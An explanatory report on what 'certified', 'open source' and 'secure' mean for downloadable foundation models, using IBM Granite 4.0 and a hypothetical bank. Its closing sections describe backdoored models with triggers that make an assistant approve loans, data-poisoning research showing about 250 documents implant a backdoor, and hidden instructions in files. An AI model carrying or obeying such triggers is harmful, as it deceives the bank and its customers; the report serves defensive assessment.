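# Certified, open-source and secure foundation models: what the labels mean and whether organisations can rely on them

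## Models, licences and certificates: the background

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is used in chatbots and coding assistants. Some developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the model itself, so that any organisation can download and run it. Suppliers of downloadable models often describe them as open source, secure and certified. "Open source" concerns the model's licence, "secure" refers to a set of properties that someone can measure, and "certified" refers to a statement by an outside party about a defined object.

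Suppose a bank wants an assistant that reads loan files and drafts letters to customers. The files are confidential, so the bank wants to run the model on its own servers, and it considers Granite 4.0, a family of language models from IBM. In the launch announcement, *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann write that the models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. They add that these are the first open models with certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI work, and that IBM signs the model files cryptographically so that anyone who downloads them can check their origin. IBM also pays outside researchers up to $100,000 for finding flaws. Soule and Bergmann write that customers can build on the models with confidence, "even in high-stakes contexts like highly regulated industries", which include banking.

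The loan-file assistant is invented, but banks do run downloaded models. At a conference in October 2026, David Abitbol, who leads AI operations at the European digital bank Revolut, said the bank serves the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to about 2,000 engineers from 56 graphics processors (AI Engineer, *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank*, 2026). He put the cost at around a tenth of Revolut's previous bill from Anthropic and OpenAI. Control of data is another motive. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, reports that business leaders mostly ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long a provider keeps it. Morgan runs Ollama, whose software runs open models, and so has a commercial interest in these concerns.

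### The model, the system and the organisation

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). "Foundation" indicates that the model is incomplete in itself and serves as a common basis from which others build models for particular tasks. The obvious alternative, "general-purpose model", would not have conveyed that the model is unfinished.

The bank mostly downloads weights, which are the numbers learned in training that, with the model's code, determine what it outputs. The largest Granite 4.0 model at launch has 32 billion weights. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, a version with three billion needs about four gigabytes of memory when the weights are stored at reduced precision. It can run on an ordinary laptop. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes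 the training data and code. Whether it is also open source depends on the definition used. The provider of a closed, hosted model keeps the weights, and customers send text to the model and get text back.

A loan officer can't use a model's weights without other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for present-day neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. At Revolut, the model is GLM 5.3. The system also includes the serving software, the coding tools that engineers use, the closed environment (sandbox) that limits what the coding agent can execute, the rules that require a person's approval for some operations, and the records that let the team reconstruct an incident. Revolut chose or built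 those parts and is responsible for them.

European law distinguishes models from systems in much the same way. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission adds that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has an interface. Usage elsewhere is looser. Sun and colleagues reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Many of the 43 define a model only by its relation to a system.

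Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show why it matters to distinguish a model from the service built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had built around the model had elicited the output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those remedies applied to the service, so any personal data the model had absorbed in training may have remained in its weights.

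The organisation that made the model is a third thing. IBM has staff, policies, procedures for choosing training data, and people who approve releases. All of these may have affected the file the bank downloads, but they are not part of it.

### How conformity assessment works

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, a practice that developed around manufactured goods. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the vocabulary standard of the two main international standards bodies, defines the practice as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of an electric coffee pot, which can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

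A requirement is a stated need or expectation, such as that no touchable part may carry a dangerous voltage. The object is whatever the requirement applies to. Here it is one type of pot, but it could also be a process, a service, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation. Evidence can come from testing, inspection or an audit. In testing, a laboratory determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. In an inspection, someone examines the object and judges it against the requirements. In an audit, an assessor collects records and other information and evaluates them objectively. Somebody then reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the pot meets the requirement, and issues a statement of conformity. The statement's scope is the range of objects and characteristics it covers. The statement gives assurance, but according to ISO/IEC this is not in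 itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

Whether an assessment can lead to certification depends on who carries it out. A manufacturer that tests its own pot is doing a first-party assessment, even if it hires a consultant to do the work under its control. A hotel chain that tests pots before ordering several thousand is a second party, because it has a user's interest in them. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object being assessed. Only a third party's statement is a certification, while the manufacturer's own is called a declaration. The table of roles in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* shows that a second party, such as the hotel chain, can test but cannot certify. Carnahan and Phelps note that declarations generally suit products whose failure would have minor consequences, or markets where penalties and recalls can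 deal with bad products.

After issuing a certificate, the certifier may keep checking, for example by taking pots from shops and testing them. ISO/IEC call this surveillance. If the pots no longer meet the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Suppose the factory also holds a certificate under ISO 9001, the standard for quality management systems. A management system is an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments and controls for some activity, in this case making products of consistent quality. Auditors check whether the firm specifies its products properly, monitors them, corrects defects and deals with complaints. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a 2009 joint communiqué from IAF and ISO, states that customers may expect a certified firm to consistently provide products that meet their requirements and the law's, though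 not necessarily to get every item right. It also states that the certificate does not imply that the product itself is certified. Either the pot or the factory can therefore be certified without the other.

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft, makes the same distinction for AI, between certifying an AI system as a product and certifying the management system of an organisation that develops, provides or uses it. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard in IBM's announcement, is a management-system standard. Under the draft, whoever runs a certification scheme should identify unambiguously which AI system or type of system it will assess. According to the drafting notes, experts disagreed over how to combine the two kinds of certificate. Some thought that having both gave the strongest grounds for trust, while others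 wanted to certify only the AI system.

### Certificates and their neighbours

People often confuse certification with accreditation. ISO's *Conformity assessment* states that ISO itself certifies nobody, so firms must get certificates from outside certification bodies. Accreditation bodies assess those certification bodies and attest that they work competently, impartially and consistently. IBM holds the certificate for Granite, issued by Schellman, a certification body that IBM describes as accredited. Soule and Bergmann write at one point that Granite received "accreditation" under ISO 42001, but the correct term in ISO/IEC's vocabulary is "certification".

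In the EU, a national accreditation body does this work. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes that body as the last level of public control in the system. Accreditation bodies declare their own conformity to a standard and may assess one another. According to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, their world association, the IAF, merged with its counterpart ILAC in 2026 to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

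A test report gives data on the samples a laboratory received, but it is not a certification. Carnahan and Phelps state that testing does not include an attestation, although a manufacturer or certifier can later base one on the results. In an auditor's opinion, familiar from company accounts, a professional examines management's statements and gives a reasoned conclusion on them, sometimes with exceptions that the reader needs to read.

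A government licence is a permission. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, contrasts voluntary certification by an independent body with mandatory certification before release, which amounts to licensing. A developer can sell its model without the voluntary certificate but not without a required licence. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification before release for all AI systems. It recorded strong support from some commentators for licensing high-risk foundation models, and a worry from others that licensing would protect established firms from newcomers. The Apache 2.0 licence on Granite, by contrast, is a copyright holder's grant of rights to use, change and share the work, and involves no government approval.

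### From "certified" to "safe to rely on"

IBM quotes Soule, who leads product management for Granite, as hoping that with "an ISO-certified open-source model" enterprises will "feel they can still rely on open source". A buyer who concludes from the certificate that the model can be relied on is assuming several premises.

A certificate states roughly that on date *t*, assessor *A* found, from evidence *E*, that object *O* met requirements *R*. The bank wants to conclude that the system it will run, *M*, has some property *P* in the bank's own use. *P* might be that the assistant never puts one customer's details into another customer's letter, or that a sentence hidden in a loan file cannot make the assistant approve the loan. To get from the certificate to that conclusion, the bank needs five premises.

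1. The certificate is about the thing the bank will run. (*O* is *M*.)
2. Its requirements entail the property the bank needs. (Whatever meets *R* has *P*.)
3. The evidence is strong enough to show it. (*E* gives good grounds for believing that *O* met *R*.)
4. The assessor is competent and independent. (*A* was able to find a failure and free to report one.)
5. The result still holds after the bank's changes and in the bank's use. (What *A* found about *O* on date *t* is true of *M* now.)

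The argument holds only if all five are true. If one is false, the model may still suit the bank's purpose, but the bank would need evidence other than the certificate to know that.

To check the first premise for the coffee pot, the buyer reads the label and confirms that the certificate covers this type of pot, not the factory or last year's design. An AI certificate can cover an organisation's management system, a process, one version of a model or a complete product, so the bank has to find out which.

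Carnahan and Phelps introduce the coffee pot to illustrate the second premise. A buyer wants to know that the pot is electrically safe, but the standard behind the certificate covers the cord and not the heating element. The pot can pass every test without anyone having looked at the part that worries the buyer. For the bank, the question is whether the requirements cover customer data or hidden instructions, and if they do, whether they set a result the model must achieve or only a procedure the developer must follow.

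The third premise is that the assessor tested enough of the right inputs, with enough access to the model, to support the statement. Carnahan and Phelps note that inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items inspected or for the lot from which the samples came. A few pots can represent a factory's output because the pots are meant to be identical. For a language model, the corresponding sample is a set of inputs drawn from all the texts that anyone might type or that a file might contain.

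The fourth premise is about people and their incentives. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the quality of the information depends on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, as well as on the activities carried out and the standard applied. A third-party certifier must make its decisions free of commercial and financial pressure. Accreditation is meant to give outsiders some reason to believe that the certifier does so and that its staff know the subject.

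The fifth and last premise is that the certifier's finding still holds after the product is changed or put to a new use. Someone may rewire the coffee pot for another country's mains voltage, or put it in a hospital ward. A bank can change a model in more ways. It may train the model further on its own letters (fine-tuning) or store the weights at lower precision so that they fit cheaper hardware (quantisation). Abitbol recommends four-bit weights for hardware like Revolut's. The bank will also write its own instructions, connect its own databases and perhaps let the assistant send the letters itself.

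## What an open-source licence settles and what it leaves open

The Apache 2.0 licence lets the bank fine-tune Granite, quantise it and connect it to its own databases without asking IBM. Sections 2 and 3 allow anyone to copy, change and pass on the work, permanently and free of charge, and to use any patents that contributors hold on what they contributed. Anyone who passes the work on need only include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. A user who sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licence.

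Under section 7, IBM provides Granite "as is", "without warranties or conditions of any kind", including any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. The user alone is responsible for deciding whether the work is suitable. Section 8 frees contributors from liability for damages, even for negligence, unless the law imposes it or they have accepted it in writing. The MIT licence, another common permissive licence, contains much the same disclaimers. If the loan assistant puts one customer's details into another customer's letter, the bank has to answer to the customer and the regulator, and the licence gives the bank no claim against IBM.

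Banks have used open-source software on similar terms for decades, so the disclaimer doesn't count against Granite in particular. Section 9 lets a supplier sell support, a warranty or an indemnity separately. A bank that wants someone else to bear part of the risk has to negotiate a contract.

A software licence may also be a poor fit for a file of weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) argues that weights are data and that developers should release them under an open-data licence. Most permissive software licences don't mention data, and the paper warns that a developer could use this gap to demand royalties once its model is in wide use. No court has tested this. The paper also cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. Some people fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and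 republish it under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do. A bank that downloads a fine-tuned model therefore has to trace the licence back to the original model.

Meta released Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models, under its own licence. Users may change and redistribute the weights, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 was released must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy, under which companies with their principal place of business in the EU get no licence for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a bank based in Frankfurt has no licence to run them, although it may use another firm's product that contains one.

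### What counts as open source for a model

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published version 1.0 of its definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. Studying or modifying a system takes more than legal permission, so developers must also provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers need not publish data that they cannot share, but they must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how they selected and filtered it. They must also list the public and purchasable datasets and say how to obtain them.

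White and colleagues sort models into three classes by how much the developer has released. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and two short documents describing the model and its data (a model card and a data card). Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and copies of the weights saved during training. A model whose licence restricts its use doesn't qualify for any class. Developers classify their own models, and outsiders can dispute the result, but no central body checks it.

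IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes Granite as a Class III model and calls this "an achievement not met by many model providers". The classification does distinguish Granite from Llama 4, whose licence disqualifies it, but it doesn't make Granite open source under the Initiative's definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for people who manage open source in organisations, list Granite, Llama and Mixtral among the commercial systems that do not comply, and give Olmo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, as an example of open-source AI.

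Those slides predate Granite 4.0. *Granite* (2026), an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, an academic database, lists the newer model's weights under Apache 2.0. It records no training code or datasheet, and it still lists the paper as forthcoming. When asked about the previous generation, IBM pointed to an open-source version of its pretraining code, but the Initiative asks for the complete code. On this evidence, Granite 4.0 doesn't meet the definition either.

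The missing documents also matter for IBM's Class III claim, because White and colleagues require a data card and a technical report for that class. They allow developers to combine documents, so the model card might satisfy both requirements. A buyer who cares about the class would have to check the model card, and do the same for Granite 4.2, which IBM now offers.

### The argument from openness to security

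Many people believe that open software is safer because anyone can examine it, and a coalition now makes a similar case for AI. In July 2026 NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and other organisations announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance*, an analysis of the launch, counts 37 organisations, which include Microsoft, Adobe and Siemens according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. This split matches the companies' commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells the processors on which organisations run downloaded models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

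NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* begins the alliance's case by pointing out that open-source code already underpins cloud computing, banking, telecommunications and government, and that communities of experts can observe it. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that joined at the launch, argues that defenders need to inspect, test, adapt and secure the AI systems they depend on, because AI is making attackers faster too. A customer of a hosted model can do these things only as far as the provider allows.

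According to noze, the founding argument rests on an incident at Hugging Face in which closed tools blocked forensic analysis. A bank could face the same problem, because staff who investigate a break-in must handle malicious code and stolen records, and a provider's safeguards may treat that work as an attack. A team with a capable model on its own servers can continue the investigation and keep the evidence in-house. NVIDIA describes a choice between defences built on open models and defences that sit "inside a few opaque systems". If every bank depended on the same few providers, an outage or a mistaken refusal at one would affect many banks at once.

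White and colleagues cite the XZ attack of 2024 as a success for open development. An attacker who had spent years winning the trust of a small software project planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ, used the public files to work out how the attack operated, and warned other developers. Linux distributors quickly went back to earlier versions.

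#### Can people inspect the weights?

The XZ attacker had hidden the harmful code in compressed test files, which reviewers don't read as they read source code. Weights are more like those files than like source code. A programmer can find the line of a banking program that checks a password and see what happens if the check fails. Whether the largest Granite 4.0 model reveals a customer's details, by contrast, depends on a great many of its 32 billion weights, which also affect other behaviour. Researchers can trace some of a model's inner workings, but nobody can read through the weights and list what the model will do. The European Open Source AI Index calls weights "the most inscrutable component" and notes that they are almost the only open part of Llama.

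Training data would be easier to examine. An investigator could search it for personal records or for passages that somebody seems to have planted, but most developers keep it private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed the size, languages and subject matter of their training data, gave any outsider access to it, and described it well enough for others to replicate it. Eight companies did none of these five things. Among the five companies with an open-weight flagship model, IBM did all of them, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data and AI21 Labs did none of them.

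Even IBM doesn't release its full training data, citing licensing restrictions, though it names the datasets and links to the public ones. It has given access to staff at its subsidiary Red Hat and to Schellman, which audited IBM for ISO 42001. The bank can read the list and download the public datasets.

The framework's classes reflect this limit. According to *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a talk by an IBM engineer who helped write the framework, Class III is enough to use a model, fine-tune it and build a product on it. Validating the developer's benchmark claims requires the code and data in Class II, and "end to end analysis and auditing" requires Class I. By this account, the class IBM chose for Granite gives the bank permission to use the model but not the materials for a full audit. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI*, which promotes Ai2's own, more complete releases, similarly argues that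 trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, including data, code and intermediate weights.

#### Can they repair it?

When a programmer repairs software, other programmers can read the changed lines and judge what else they affect. A developer usually repairs a model by training it further on examples of the right behaviour. This shifts many weights at once and can alter answers unrelated to the fault. The licence allows the bank to do this to Granite and share the result. But if the fault came from something in the original training data, the bank can't remove that data and retrain the model.

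*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that a program's source code is the form in which a programmer would choose to change it. The people the Open Source Initiative consulted concluded that the equivalent for an AI system is the weights together with the training software, the software that created the dataset and all the training data that the developer can legally share.

Repairs also have to reach users. White and colleagues observe that once somebody has downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. IBM can publish a better version of Granite but can't install it at the bank. If the bank doesn't follow IBM's announcements, it may keep running a version with a fault that IBM has already fixed.

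#### Has anyone looked?

The licence permits inspection but doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he noticed a slow login, before most users had installed the affected versions. With less attention or worse luck, it would have spread much further. IBM pays outside researchers for successful attacks on Granite, which makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws. Open weights also help attackers, because they can practise on their own copy for as long as they like without a provider monitoring them.

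The argument from software applies best to the code around the model. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes one of the alliance's first contributions, NOOA, an open-source framework from NVIDIA for testing and controlling AI agents and checking what they have done. Programmers can read and patch it like any other software. The bank's loan assistant will need such code to control which files the model can access and whether it can send a letter.

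The alliance also wants open models to be used to defend other systems. Evidence that they help security teams does not show that Granite itself resists attack, because a model can be excellent at finding flaws in a bank's software and still obey an instruction hidden in a loan file.

#### What open weights do provide

Defenders of open weights can argue that people can test them even though nobody can read them. The bank can put hidden instructions into thousands of invented loan files, run them through Granite and count how often the assistant obeys. It doesn't need a provider's permission, and no provider can close its account for suspicious activity. Another laboratory can repeat the tests on the same weights and compare results. Customers of hosted models can run tests too, but only within the provider's rules and usually without access to the model's internal calculations.

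The downloaded file doesn't change, so a test result from March still applies to it in October. Providers change and withdraw hosted models. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for labelling and retiring versions. IBM does have one, and gives at least 90 days' notice before retiring a Granite model from watsonx, its hosted service. A bank that uses Granite through watsonx must then move to another version, while a bank with its own copy can keep running it without IBM's later corrections.

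Running the model locally also lets the bank keep the loan files on its own machines. With a hosted service, the bank relies on the provider's promise about what it stores. IBM, for example, says it does not log what customers send to the models on watsonx. With its own copy, the bank can enforce that rule itself if it secures its servers. But keeping the files in-house won't stop the assistant from mixing up two customers or following an instruction hidden in a file.

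These advantages are substantial, and for a bank with good engineers they may be enough reason to choose the model. They make it easier for the bank to find out whether the model is secure enough for its purpose, but someone still has to run the security tests and the model has to do well on them.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, which a supplier might present as a sign of official approval. Under article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's nearest equivalent to a foundation model, has four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a free and open-source model is exempt from the first two and, if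 based outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act doesn't require the training code or detailed data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition does, so a model can qualify under the Act without meeting that definition. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits users to research or sets a threshold on their number of customers. Llama 4's licence has such a threshold. Under the Act's recitals, providers that charge for the model also lose the exemption.

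The copyright and training-summary duties remain because, according to the recitals, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. IBM estimates 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Granite 3.0 8B, about one-eighteenth of the threshold.

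Article 2 separately exempts open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list. The bank's assistant may fall outside that category if it only drafts letters, but if it scores the applicants, the duties for high-risk systems apply whatever licence the model has.

No authority examines a model before its provider uses the exemption, so the exemption isn't a finding that the model is safe. It also reduces the information the provider owes to firms like the bank. Legislators accepted this because they regarded a model with published weights and documentation as already highly transparent. But a bank that wants to know how its model behaves under attack may find little about it in the published material.

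### What a transparency score measures

On its page about trust, safety and security, IBM also cites its top ranking in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues at Stanford and other universities. They scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM got 95 for Granite 3.3, the highest score in the index's three editions, against an average of about 41. The researchers distinguish transparency, which is public access to information, from openness, which is public access to at least the weights. The company Writer, which doesn't release the weights of its flagship model, came second with 72, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which publish their weights, all finished in the bottom half.

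Companies get points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. One indicator covers measures against theft of the weights. IBM answered that it controls access before release and that afterwards anyone can download them. It got the point, and would also have got it for saying that it had no protection at all. Another indicator covers publishing the results of risk tests. IBM reported results for Granite 3.0 8B on AttaQ, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, on which higher scores are better. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories, but IBM would have got the same point for scores of 0.3. The model's lowest score was for leaking personal information, the category closest to the bank's worry.

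IBM lost a point because it did not measure how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. None of the 13 companies disclosed this overlap, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen and badly on new ones.

IBM discloses that it holds back a release if the model's average AttaQ score is below 0.8, and it publishes the prompts. The bank can therefore run the same prompts on the version it downloaded, look at the personal-information category separately, and decide whether IBM's threshold is high enough for letters to its customers.

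## Whether a model file is authentic and free of hidden behaviour

Before the bank tests its copy of Granite, it should make sure that the copy is the one IBM published. Someone could have altered the files on a download site or uploaded a lookalike under a similar name. The bank can check for this by verifying IBM's signature with a free program. A valid signature is little evidence that the files are safe to load, and no evidence that the weights are free of hidden behaviour.

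### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. For SHA-256, a common hash function, the length is 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

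A hash on a download page doesn't show where the file came from, because an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Publishers therefore add a digital signature, which they create with a private key that only they hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to produce a new signature.

A large model consists of many files, including the weights in several pieces, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adopted a common format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the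 publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for OpenSSF's program, a verifier first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If an attacker has changed the weights, the hashes won't match, and if the attacker has also changed the manifest, the signature will be invalid.

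The verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists several signing options, from a bare key to a certificate from a recognised authority. IBM uses Sigstore, which lets the signer log in to an account instead of keeping a key secret for years. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to the account and records the signing in a public log. Google (2025) recommends this method for models partly because it stops anyone from showing different users different versions of the same model.

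IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) on Hugging Face. It tells users to specify the IBM account and login service they expect when they verify a signature. Without the account name, the check would not catch a tampered copy that an attacker had correctly signed with their own account. IBM still describes model signing as experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. NVIDIA nevertheless uses the same format to sign each model version in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it.

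A valid signature on IBM's Granite model files shows that somebody with access to IBM's account signed exactly those files. If an intruder had altered the weights before IBM signed them, the signature would still be valid. This is much less than Soule and Bergmann suggest when they write that certification and signing confirm Granite's adherence to "internationally recognized best practices for security, governance and transparency".

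The signature also stops matching as soon as anyone changes the files. Soule and Bergmann name Ollama, LM Studio and Docker Hub among the places that offer Granite. If someone has quantised a copy or converted it to another format for one of these, even if they did so honestly, the files have new hashes and IBM's signature on the Hugging Face version doesn't cover them. Nor does it cover the bank's own fine-tuned version, but the bank can sign that itself and set its servers to load only models that carry its signature.

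### What a bill of materials records

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts of a product and how they fit together. Software companies adopted the idea in the 2010s, first to track licences and later to find components with known security flaws. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes the version for AI, which covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. The Linux Foundation is extending SPDX, its format for software bills of materials, to AI, and OWASP, a non-profit for software security, is doing the same with its CycloneDX format.

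IBM has published information about the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in JSON, a format that programs can read. Most developers put such information in a model card written as ordinary text, each in its own way. If researchers discovered that somebody had planted harmful documents in a public dataset, a bank that runs twenty models could search machine-readable records in seconds for the models trained on that dataset. IBM Research calls the Granite files a first step and says that a full bill of materials will take more work.

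The entries are the developer's own statements. Sharif, who has submitted a draft standard on the subject to the Internet Engineering Task Force, observes that SPDX and CycloneDX document a model's lineage but don't verify it cryptographically. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers sign training-data sources and similar details along with the model. The bank would then know that IBM made a particular statement about its data, but would still have to trust that it was true.

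### Files that run code

Model weights are numbers, but some of the file formats used to store them can also hold instructions. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, long stored weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can put malware in a model file or its metadata so that loading the model is enough to run the attacker's code. At the bank, that code would run on a server that holds loan files.

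The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed to avoid this problem, stores a short description of each table, followed by the numbers. The file contains no code for the loading program to run, although a flaw in that program could still cause trouble. The bank can usually tell the format from the file name and can refuse pickle files.

Some models also need Python code from the same repository because the standard libraries don't yet support their design. A safe weight format doesn't protect the user then, because the user has to allow the publisher's code to run. Somebody at the bank should read that code first, as they would for any other software. The libraries used to serve a model need the same care. Attackers have compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling models.

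Malware scanners look for code known to be harmful and for function calls that a model file should not need. Microsoft scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue this way. A scanner can miss a new or well-disguised attack, so a clean scan of a pickle file gives less protection than using a format that cannot contain code. Malware scanners also do not examine how the weights will make the model behave.

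The bank should also record which version it checked. A repository name on Hugging Face refers to whatever files are currently there, and the owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can replace them. If the bank's servers fetch the model by name each time they start, they may load files that nobody at the bank has scanned or tested. The bank can prevent this by pinning the model, which means fetching it by its revision identifier, a hash that always refers to the same files.

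*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for such decisions. A repository name without a pinned revision scores 1 for identity, a pinned revision scores 2, and a pinned revision backed by signatures or similar checks scores 3. Brandes also scores the authority that an organisation gives the file, which is 3 if the model can affect a regulated process or runs its publisher's code in production. The file's identity, its route into the organisation, and the organisation's ability to withdraw it quickly must each score at least as high as its authority. By this rule, the bank should pin and verify Granite, and admit it only through a controlled process with scanning and approval. Brandes gives reasons for the scale but has not measured whether organisations that follow it suffer fewer attacks.

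### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Even after the bank has done all this, its model could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the model might recommend approval for any loan application that contains a certain odd phrase. The weights would still be ordinary numbers in a safe format, and the publisher's signature would still be valid because the publisher signed the model after training it. Researchers have built many models with backdoors of this kind. Microsoft notes that in earlier experiments by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors.

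Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find the trigger. If it occurs in one random prompt in a billion, the chance of meeting it at least once in a million independent test prompts is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. The bank would need around three billion prompts for a 95% chance. Looked at from the other side, a million tests without a failure support the claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that failures occur in fewer than about three prompts per million. That would be a very good result for accidental errors. The trigger in this example is 3,000 times rarer.

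Even these figures understate the tester's difficulty, because the tester must also recognise the bad answer when it appears, and a wrongly approved loan can look much like a rightly approved one. A trigger that is rare in ordinary use can still cause frequent harm, because the attacker knows the phrase and can put it in every application. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026), a paper from Red Hat, states that benchmark scores give no information about a payload that activates only on a trigger.

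#### How few documents are enough

People other than the developer can also introduce hidden behaviour. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can publish material meant to change what a model learns. Planting such material in training data is called poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

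Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stays roughly the same as models get larger. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were designed to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not reliably create the backdoor at any model size, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

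The smaller Granite 4.0 models fall within this range of sizes, but the largest exceeds it. The team does not know whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, and the backdoor has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Even so, IBM's practice of naming its datasets is of limited help in finding a backdoor, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger would be looking for a few hundred documents among many millions.

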